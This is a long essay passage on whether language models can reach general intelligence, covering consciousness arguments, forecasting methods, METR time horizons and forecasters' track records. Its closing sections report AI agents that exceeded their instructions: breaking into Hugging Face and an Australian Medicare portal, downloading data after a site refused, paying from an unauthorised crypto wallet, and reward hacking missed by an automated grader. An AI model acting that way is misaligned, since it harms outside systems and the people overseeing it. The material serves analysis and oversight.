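David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a founder of quantum computing, disagrees with Penrose about what computers can do. In an essay from the magazine *Aeon*, abridged by the Oxford Martin School (2012), he argued that AGI must be possible, because a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can emulate any physical process, including a brain. But he thought that researchers had made no progress towards AGI in sixty years, and that "the whole problem of developing AGIs is a matter of philosophy".

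Gizmodo's *Will philosophy unlock the puzzle that is artificial intelligence?* reported that Deutsch was calling for a breakthrough in understanding how human cognition and consciousness work. His essay discusses creativity much more than consciousness, and defines it as the ability to create new explanations. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he thinks people create explanations by guessing and then criticising their guesses. He thinks nobody knows how to write a program that does the same. He calls self-awareness, in the sense of recognising oneself in a mirror, trivial to program and fairly useless. He says the problem of subjective sensations is "intimately connected" with AGI, but he doesn't explain the connection or use it in his argument.

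In 2022, the charitable Future Fund offered prizes, called the AI Worldview Prize, for essays that changed its mind about when AGI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. One entry used Deutsch's ideas to argue that AGI would be much harder to build than people expected, because programmers would first have to understand creativity, free will, emotions and consciousness. The entry relied on Deutsch's rule that if you can't program something, you haven't understood it. That rule implies that understanding something is enough to program it, but it doesn't imply that understanding is necessary, which the argument requires.

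The same entry said that machine learning couldn't cope with, for example, a board game in which new pieces keep appearing and nobody explains their rules. GPT-6 Astra can now work out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them, but the rules of those games stay fixed during play. The entry also held that nobody can give a probability for AGI by a certain date, because nobody can predict what people will discover. If so, nobody can know that AGI is far off either.

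Deutsch's later *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) applies more directly to LLMs. It argues that to build an AGI, developers will have to stop defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it. A chess program improves by confining its search to moves that lead towards checkmate. An AGI could decide mid-game to play for an interesting position, or invent a different game, but a program that can consider only ways of winning will never produce those ideas.

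Developers kept training models to meet testable objectives, and this year's proofs are strong evidence that such training can produce something new. They are weaker evidence that models can choose which problems to work on, because people had already posed these problems.

In September 2025, Altman asked Deutsch whether a future model would count as AGI if it solved quantum gravity and could explain why it chose the problem and how it solved it. "I think it would, yes," Deutsch replied. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* explains that he sees thinking as primarily choosing one's motivations. VentureBeat lists a candidate framework for quantum gravity among the results AI helped produce in November 2026. That result doesn't pass Altman's test, because a candidate framework isn't a solution and people still set the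 agenda. But if a model trained to meet testable objectives did pass, Deutsch would have to give up his 2019 claim about training.

### Building things before understanding them

In the same 1950 paper, Turing answered an objection about consciousness. The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said the year before that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that, taken to its extreme, this view means you can be sure a machine thinks only by being the machine. He added that the same would be true of other people, so we follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He imagined an examiner asking a machine why its sonnet compares someone to a summer's day and not a winter's day. Teachers use oral exams like this to find out whether a pupil understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion".

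Turing accepted that consciousness is mysterious, but he didn't think the mysteries had to be solved before he could answer whether a machine could pass as human in a text conversation. His remark is about judging a machine rather than building one, but if developers can recognise success without a theory of consciousness, they can also try different methods and keep the ones that work.

People have often built things before understanding how they work. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines by 1712, more than a century before physicists worked out the laws of thermodynamics. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that AGI is impossible because nobody can model the brain accurately enough. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2024) replies that people build steam engines without a complete mathematical model of them, and that AGI doesn't have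 to copy the brain. He also cites the computer scientist Edward Fredkin's remark that we can fly even though we still don't understand feathers.

Evolution produced conscious, intelligent animals without any theory of consciousness. Deutsch calls the evolution of our ancestors the only known case of thought starting. He considers evolving an AGI from a population of ape-like programs in a virtual environment. He doesn't say this couldn't work, but he objects that it might cause vast suffering and might produce a society that suppresses new ideas.

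Deutsch's account of human evolution, if correct, also gives some unexpected support to the idea that training a system to imitate could in principle make it creative. He argues that creativity evolved because it helped people copy each other's behaviour. The benefits of innovation can't have driven the evolution of the human brain, he says, because for hundreds of thousands of years hardly anyone benefited from any. To copy someone making a fire, you have to guess what each step is for, and guessing takes creativity. Pretraining also puts a network under pressure to imitate people, or at least what they write. But predicting text is a narrower task than learning a whole culture, and Deutsch denied in 2019 that any AI could imitate new and complex behaviour in this way.

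People who think a theory is needed can answer that something guided progress in each of these cases. Newcomen could see whether his engine pumped water, early aircraft designers could watch birds, and selection guided evolution for hundreds of millions of years. Nobody can measure consciousness, so a developer can't tell whether a change to a model brought it any closer to being conscious.

This argument is a good answer to someone who wants to build a conscious machine, but a much weaker one to someone who wants an intelligent machine, because developers can measure success at many tasks and have people as a working example. Natural selection favoured animals that behaved in useful ways, without any measure of consciousness, and consciousness still arose in at least some of them.

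Training can also give a network abilities that nobody planned or noticed. GPT-J adds numbers by representing them on a helix, which Kantamneni and Tegmark discovered years after the model's release. If consciousness helps a system solve problems, training that rewards solving them may favour consciousness too, whether or not anyone recognises the result. The more strongly intelligence depends on consciousness, the stronger this pressure would be. The claim that intelligence requires consciousness therefore makes it easier to see how developers could produce both without a theory of consciousness. They may still fail, because training can't give a network something that its design or hardware rules out, and Penrose believes that consciousness is ruled out in this way.

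### Intelligence without experience

Other researchers think that intelligence and consciousness can exist without each other. Roughly, intelligence is what a system can do and consciousness is what it feels. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that we tend to assume they go together because they do in us. He thinks that consciousness may depend on the biological processes that keep an organism alive, in which case a computer could become far more intelligent without feeling anything.

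Seth's view depends on facts about living things that scientists haven't established. In *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), Lerchner tries to reach a similar conclusion about computers by analysing what computation is. Lerchner works at Google DeepMind but doesn't speak for the company (PPC Land, *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious*, 2026).

Suppose a chip goes from physical state p to physical state p′. On the usual definition, it carries out a computation from A to A′ if there is a mapping f such that

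f(p) = A and f(p′) = A′

Lerchner asks where f comes from. The same sequence of voltages could stand for a melody, the melody played backwards or a series of share prices, and the voltages alone don't determine which. Someone has to decide which physical states count as which symbols. Lerchner calls this person the "mapmaker" and argues that a mapmaker must already be conscious, so computation depends on consciousness and can't create it. In Lerchner's view, a computer that simulates thinking has no experience, just as one that simulates photosynthesis makes no glucose. Adding cameras and robot arms wouldn't change this. An artificial system might still be conscious because of what it is physically made of, but not because of the program it runs.

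The argument's weak step is the one from descriptions to experience. A scientist could also map a brain's activity onto a melody or a series of share prices, and the brain would be no less conscious. Whatever a chip's voltages stand for, one still triggers the next in the same way, and someone who thinks that consciousness depends on a system's organisation can say that this pattern of causes is what matters. Lerchner responds that people decide which voltages count as the same symbol. But engineers build a chip so that small differences in voltage usually don't affect what happens next, and this is true of the chip however people interpret it. *Computation enables action*, a reply on LessWrong, praises some of Lerchner's new concepts but calls the idea that conscious AI is impossible absurd, on the grounds that there is nothing magical about biological brains.

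Whether or not the argument succeeds, Lerchner doesn't use it to predict any limit on what AI can do. The paper describes AGI as "a highly sophisticated, non-sentient tool" and says that judging whether AI is conscious requires an account of computation, not a finished theory of consciousness. It does hold that real concepts are made of experience, so a machine would manipulate symbols without having concepts, much like the man in Searle's Chinese room. Someone who defines intelligence as having concepts in this sense could agree with Lerchner and conclude that no computer will ever be intelligent, but that conclusion wouldn't help anyone predict when computers will be able to do most human jobs.

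Experts surveyed have mostly doubted that existing AI systems are conscious, and they disagree about future ones. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of academic philosophers, about 3% accepted or leaned towards the view that some AI systems of the time were conscious, and about 39% that some future systems will be. Noemi Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers in 2024. The researchers' median estimate of the chance that AI with subjective experience would exist was 1% for that year, 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100. Neither survey measured how many experts think general intelligence requires consciousness. Both came before the mathematical results of 2026, which may have changed some experts' views.

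## How forecasts built on each view have fared

A researcher who thinks LLMs are a dead end can still expect AGI soon if another method seems close, and one who thinks they are the route can still expect a long wait. A forecast has to cover both possibilities:

P(AGI by 2030) = P(path) × P(by 2030 | path) + P(not path) × P(by 2030 | not path)

P(path) is the probability that LLMs, including the training and software developers add to them, lead to AGI. The vertical bar means "given", so P(by 2030 | path) is the probability of AGI by 2030 if LLMs are a path to it.

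### A sceptic and a believer

Suppose, for illustration, that two people agree AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2030 if LLMs are a path to it and a 5% chance if they aren't. The sceptic thinks there is a 20% chance that LLMs are a path, and so forecasts 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 16%. The believer puts that chance at 80% and forecasts 49%. The forecasts differ only because the two disagree about whether LLMs are a path.

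Now both see a result that is three times as likely if LLMs are a path to general intelligence as if they aren't. By Bayes' rule, both multiply their odds by three. The sceptic's odds rise from 0.25 (0.2/0.8) to 0.75, a probability of about 0.43, and the sceptic's forecast rises to about 29%. The believer's probability rises to 0.92 and the believer's forecast to 56%. They are still 27 points apart after interpreting the evidence in the same way, and someone who started with a probability of zero would stay there whatever the evidence.

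People also disagree about how strongly a result supports either view. Someone who thinks mathematics never required general intelligence will consider this year's proofs about equally likely whether language models are a path to general intelligence or only pattern-matching, so the proofs will hardly change the odds they give each view.

The sceptic's forecast can depend as much on the 5% chance of AGI by 2030 if LLMs aren't a path to it as on their view of LLMs. That chance might be 30% if LLMs speed up the search for a design that is a path. The sceptic's forecast would then be 36%, even if their view of LLMs stayed the same. Sutton, who doubts that LLMs are the route, has said in talks since the 2010s that there is a 25% chance of people understanding how to build human-level AI by 2030.

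### How long a task AI can finish

One way to estimate dates is to extend a trend, and the trend that forecasters cite most is a measure of task length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that the model should complete half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve, which one can write as

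P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% horizon, and b sets how fast the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is 40 hours and b is 1, the model completes half of 40-hour tasks and 80% of 10-hour tasks.

The horizon measures difficulty, not how long an agent can work unattended. It also doesn't mean that a model has an even chance on every task of that length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

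By May 2026, the tasks had become too easy to measure the best models well, and METR warned that time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment and colleagues published an update in November with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months (about 110 days). *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives longer doubling times for earlier periods: about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

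Small differences in the doubling time soon produce large differences in the forecast. A 40-hour horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would reach about 400 hours after one year and 4,000 hours (roughly two working years) after two. At the older rate of doubling every seven months, it would reach only about 430 hours after two years.

The doubling time of METR's time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, whereas a plausible systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

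A steady doubling time needn't mean steady progress in ability, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore took a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

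Forecasters can extend this trend without deciding whether LLMs understand anything, but they have to assume that whatever lengthened the horizon will keep working and that the ability to do longer tasks of this kind leads to AGI. Marcus could accept all the data and still reject the second assumption, because the original tasks were self-contained and a program could check the answers.

The November update included tasks that were harder to check, and the results gave him some support. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work,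 and none met Epoch AI's standard for its employees.

The gap between benchmark results and real work looks very large in Naam's comparison with data from inside the AI companies. For 1 September, a reconstruction from benchmarks gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its internal work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). However, the ratios compare quite different kinds of task, and real work depends on context that METR deliberately leaves out of its tasks. The comparison is therefore a good reason not to read "a working week" as a week of someone's job, though it gives little reason to doubt that models are improving.

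### From task length to a date

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within about a year. In its forecasting model, the group has relied on METR's time horizons to estimate when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

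Forecasters have to judge how long a horizon such a system needs. In Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut this requirement from three years to one, at 80% reliability, after being impressed by Claude Opus 4.6. With a doubling time of four months, that change brings the date forward by about six months. The shorter requirement and faster measured progress helped move his median from late 2029 to mid-2028.

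Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge this weakness in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, saying it is unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. As a made-up example, suppose programmers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, a gain of 0.5. If that gain doubled every six months, it would reach 8 after two years, and they would work nine times as fast. This method still relies on the doubling continuing.

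METR then estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* forecast. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of one before 2029 at only 50%.

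That is a large change to base on one assessment. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by a speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to METR, much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders can't check which one is right.

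### Surveys and forecasting panels

Surveys that ask AI researchers when they expect AGI leave each respondent to judge whether LLMs are a path to it. These surveys are useful if people who build AI have some idea where it is heading, but the answers depend heavily on the wording of the question. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about automating every occupation, the combined forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should have been much closer.

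One survey comes close to measuring how likely researchers think it is that LLMs are a path to general intelligence. In 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence reported that 76% of its respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. This is strong evidence that scepticism was a mainstream view among researchers, but it doesn't mean that they gave the path a 24% chance. If the 76% gave it a 20% chance on average and the others gave it 70%, the overall average would be 32%. "Scaling up current approaches" also doesn't cover everything companies have done since, such as adding new kinds of training and new harnesses. A respondent might have doubted scaling and still expected AGI from a system built around an LLM.

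Panels of trained forecasters instead usually start from how often similar things have happened before, which protects them against hype. The so-called superforecasters among them have excellent records on geopolitical questions. But relying on their AI forecasts means assuming that skill at predicting elections and wars carries over to technology, and that the past contains something similar enough to AGI to compare it with.

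In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament comparing superforecasters with experts on risks to humanity, with questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and disease. Its 2025 follow-up, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, scored the questions that had resolved. In July 2025, AI systems achieved gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6%.

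The logarithmic penalty used in pretraining can also score people's forecasts. On this question, the penalty is 3.8 for the superforecasters and 2.5 for the experts, compared with 0.7 for a forecast of 50%. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

The follow-up found no relationship between how accurately people forecast the next three years and how likely they thought human extinction was. Neither side can therefore use this record to show that its long-run view deserves more trust. The test covered only those three years and included many subjects other than AI, so it can't rule out a weak relationship.

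### Eighteen months of forecasts

The most recent review, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), compared forecasts from the previous 18 months, a period of very fast progress, with what happened. Superforecasters and the public had expected far too little progress. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. According to Todd, anyone who expected the leaders' six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have done well.

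Todd was more bullish than most, but still predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September. Most forecasters expected METR's time horizon at 80% reliability to reach three hours by the end of the year, and it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to be $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July.

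The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an important open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd, who had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027, reports that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, with OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations.

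Forecasts about the wider economy held up much better. Todd and most others expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, and Todd finds none. So forecasters mainly underestimated what AI could do and how much AI companies would earn. People who doubted that benchmark scores would quickly turn into economic change have been right so far.

These misses are also closer to one mistake than to several. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and Todd often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, so forecasts of mathematics, coding and revenue were all too low. A slowdown next year could likewise make the most bullish forecasters all wrong at once.

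### Dated predictions from sceptics and optimists

A fair test for both sides is whether the event the forecaster named had happened by the date they gave. In 2024, Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than the smartest human within two years. In January 2025, Marcus predicted that there would be no AGI that year. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits a January 2026 forecast that the best 50% time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of that year.

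*AI 2027* made many predictions specific enough to score. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, graded those for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that progress on the measurable ones was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. In July they raised this estimate to about 75%.

| Prediction | What happened | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Musk: AI smarter than any human by April 2026 | It hadn't arrived | Too early |
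| Marcus: no AGI in 2025 | None, on most definitions | Right |
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code by September 2025 | Anthropic reported over 90% of its own code for September 2026 | Too early |
| *AI 2027*: pace of progress | About 75% of the predicted pace by July 2026 | Too early |
| *AI 2027*: top AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026 | Anthropic was earning around $65 billion | Too low |
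| Cotra: a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026 | About a working week by November | Too low |

Optimists who predicted that AI would reach human level or take over a whole activity tended to expect it too soon. Forecasters who made numerical predictions about a specific skill tended to underestimate how quickly AI would improve at it, even when they expected fast progress.

Marcus deserves little credit for correctly predicting that there would be no AGI in 2025, because almost everyone would have given that a high probability. He did worse on mathematics. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict the recent advances. Todd reports that Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy". By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of open mathematical problems.

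Robert de Neufville, a professional forecaster, is another sceptic who has changed his mind. In 2025, he wrote that the best LLMs couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, and suspected that they were the wrong tool for the job. His judgement was probably right at the time, but it held for only about a year. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) now thinks the best LLMs are close. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its benchmark.

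Some fast scenarios have also missed. Greenblatt had thought a time horizon of eight hours by August 2025 was plausible, but GPT-5's was just over two hours. Much of the sceptical case can't be scored this way, because LeCun's claim that LLMs are a dead end and Bender's claim that they understand nothing don't come with dates.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, wins his bet with Marcus if AI can do at least eight of ten agreed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, mastering an unfamiliar video game within hours, writing more than 10,000 lines of code without bugs and turning published proofs into a form that a program can check. Three of the ten set a much higher standard, requiring a Pulitzer-calibre book, an Oscar-calibre screenplay and a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery.

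Brundage can lose only two tasks and still win, so he needs at least one of those three even if AI does everything else. GPT-6 Astra's games and this year's machine-checked proofs make two of the ordinary tasks look within reach. But a panel of judges has to decide, and success with proofs won't count toward the screenplay task. The bet is still open, and it tests breadth and reliability better than any single benchmark does.

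### Forecasts at the end of 2026

People now forecast several different things under the name of AGI, or close to it:

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shane Legg | "Minimal AGI" | Over 50% before 2028, provisionally 65% |
| Demis Hassabis | The full range of human cognitive abilities | Two to three years away |
| Lifland and colleagues | A superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
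| Dwarkesh Patel | AI that matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | AI that beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Medians of 2047 and 2050 |

Legg and Hassabis, who both co-founded DeepMind, define AGI differently, so their forecasts are less alike than they look. Legg's 65% estimate, reported in Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026), is for a system that can do the kinds of cognitive things people typically can, which is a much lower bar than matching the best people. Hassabis's definition requires a system to do everything the human mind can. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reports that he has proposed testing whether a system trained only on what was known in 1911 could derive general relativity, which hardly any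 human could do.

Hassabis has also said that AGI may need one or two further breakthroughs. He therefore expects it soon but isn't sure that today's methods are enough. That position is consistent with the formula, though people arguing about LLMs often overlook it.

The Forecasting Research Institute's milestone in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) is stricter in another way. AI has to outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, so falling short in just one delays the milestone. If there were 100 such occupations and AI had an independent 99% chance of mastering each by some date, the chance of mastering them all would be only 37%. Real occupations aren't independent, but requiring all of them still makes the date later. Assuming AI reaches the milestone this century, the median expert forecast was 2050 and the median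 superforecaster forecast was 2047.

Different definitions probably explain much of the twenty-year gap between this panel and Legg, though not all of it. The panel answered in April and May, before most of the year's mathematical results. Superforecasters also underestimated AI in both of the records above, so there is reason to expect an earlier date than their median. It is unclear how much earlier, because those errors concerned benchmarks and revenue over a few years, while this question covers every office job over decades.

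Patel, a podcaster, has made the largest public change in forecast. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), published in November, Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change. The sceptic in the worked example made the same kind of update, and its size depends on how well success in mathematics predicts success in work that nobody can check automatically.

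Erdil, an AI researcher, remains more doubtful. Two weeks later, in a debate on Patel's podcast, he gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. Full automation may require more than expertise in every field, so the ten-year gap between 2030 and 2040 partly reflects different milestones. But Erdil's 20% estimate is for much the same milestone that Patel expects by 2030, so different definitions don't explain that disagreement. It is largely about how far AI can speed up its own development, which METR tried to measure at Anthropic using evidence the public can't see.

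## Whether a system can be dangerous without understanding

A system can do serious harm without understanding anything, so showing that language models lack understanding would not be enough to show that they aren't a serious risk. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a small program that copied itself from computer to computer. Nobody thinks the program understood anything, but by the usual estimate it hit about a tenth of the machines then on the internet, partly because a design mistake made it spread much faster than Morris intended.

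A more careful sceptic would limit the premise to the harms people fear from advanced AI, such as a system that plans around attempts to stop it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, answered this version in *Human Compatible* (2019). Suppose you analyse a program's code and find that it will form and carry out a plan that destroys the human race, much as a chess program forms and carries out a plan to beat you. If you then learned that running the code would also create consciousness, your prediction would not change. Russell concludes that "it's competence, not consciousness, that matters".

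The argument also applies to understanding, if understanding is something in addition to a system's abilities. If the people outside Searle's room asked how to make a weapon, the man's answers would be just as useful to them as a native speaker's.

Russell's argument that a system can be dangerous without understanding doesn't work if "understanding" means the ability to do the task. A system that lacks understanding in that sense also lacks competence, and Bender and Koller expected the octopus in their thought experiment to fail at useful tasks. Russell's argument makes danger depend on what a system can do, but it doesn't establish how much LLMs can do. Russell once thought little of them. Bender reports that he called language models "randomized parrots" in a 2020 email, the year before the phrase "stochastic parrot" appeared in print. That view was consistent with *Human Compatible*,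 which he had already published, because the book warned about competent machines of any design.

### Failure and unwanted success

A system can do harm by failing at something people trusted it to do. In 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had thought ChatGPT was a kind of search engine, and when he asked it whether one of the cases was real, it answered that the case was real.

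A system can also do harm by succeeding at something nobody wanted. Russell compares this to King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and found that his food did too.

If Bender is right about LLMs, the first kind of harm is more likely, because people who imagine a mind behind any fluent text will rely on systems they shouldn't. Marcus's view also suggests that systems will fail, mostly in unusual cases where nobody can check the answer automatically. If Sutskever is right, such failures should become rarer as models improve. But it should become a bigger problem that systems meet their objectives in unwanted ways, because a more capable system can find more ways to meet an objective, including some its developers would have forbidden if they had thought of them.

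But a lack of understanding can also make a system more likely to succeed at something people didn't want it to do. A system might be very good at getting past obstacles but poor at telling which ones people meant it to respect. Marcus and LeCun both accept that LLMs do well at coding, so their doubts about general intelligence give little reason to rule out an agent that is skilled with computers and has bad judgement.

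### Agents that went beyond their instructions

OpenAI has published cases that look much like this on a disclosures page, which it set up after its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counted 19 cases by mid-October, most from May or June. All involve misalignment, which Forlini defines as a model failing to follow instructions or taking actions that its developer did not authorise and would not have wanted.

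In one case, an internal model on a research task downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission, after the site had refused its first request. In another, a model in the GPT-5.6 Sol family had a task that required a payment, and it paid from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers hadn't given it. In both cases the model's written reasoning included the question of whether the action was ethical, and the model then went ahead. The second model's reasoning described the money as "effectively abandoned".

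In the best-known incident, an OpenAI agent working on a health research task got into the Australian government's Medicare Statistics Portal in June, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that it accessed both public and non-public files. The government didn't find out until September, and Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026) describes officials as furious about the delay. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

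In at least the hospital, payment and Medicare cases, the agents were doing tasks that people had set rather than pursuing projects of their own, and the harm came from how they did them. Yoshua Bengio suspects that training encouraged this kind of behaviour in the Hugging Face incident. Forlini quotes him explaining that when the scoring program misses the cheating, "it pays out anyway", which makes the same cheat more likely next time.

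Training could teach a model to cheat without the model ever understanding that it is cheating. As a toy example, suppose that a model gets the right answer 40% of the time when it solves a task honestly and 90% of the time when it uses data it isn't allowed to use. The grader gives 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for cheating that it detects. If it detects half of the cheating, then cheating earns 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 points on average and honest work earns 0.40, so training will favour cheating. The grader has to detect more than about 56% of the cheating before honest work scores higher.

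The hospital case involved both kinds of harm. One model succeeded in getting the data, and a second, which OpenAI used as an automated grader, failed to flag the behaviour consistently and marked some of the responses as correct.

The published cases don't show how often this happens, but *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) gives some evidence. It covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. An automated search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. This suggests such incidents are rare, but only 9.2 million of the transcripts got past a first scan for signs of internet access, and an earlier search had missed one of the four incidents.

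### Safe because incapable

When an AI company argues in writing that its models are safe enough, it can make three kinds of claim, which correspond to the three factors in

P(harm) = P(can) × P(does | can) × P(not stopped | does)

Here "can" means that the model is able to cause the harm, and "does" means that it takes actions that would cause the harm if nothing stopped them. An argument that the first factor is small is an inability argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes all three kinds of claim about misalignment. It argues that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities" (roughly, the ability to do serious damage unnoticed), that severe misalignment Anthropic doesn't know about is unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in most of the cases it considers.

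Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR reviewed this part of the report in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could veto the review but made no redactions, and METR says its conclusions didn't change. The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of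 the report.

An inability argument says a model is safe because it lacks the capabilities to cause serious harm, so how long it holds depends on who is right about what LLMs can do. If LeCun is right that they are a dead end, the argument could hold for years, at least for harms that require general intelligence. If Pachocki is right that transformative capabilities are close, it could fail within months. Companies that expect to build much more capable models soon are therefore relying, for now, on not having built them yet.

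METR's other reviews of Anthropic's models suggest how quickly such an argument can weaken. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It found the evidence inadequate, partly because the staff survey was too small and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, because its own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating a key field indicated that the model couldn't do it.

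A month later, METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Claude Mythos 5 and could not put an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully automate weeks-long frontier research projects, partly because the model sometimes misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success. By November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, although METR still judged the risk of catastrophe from those models to be low.

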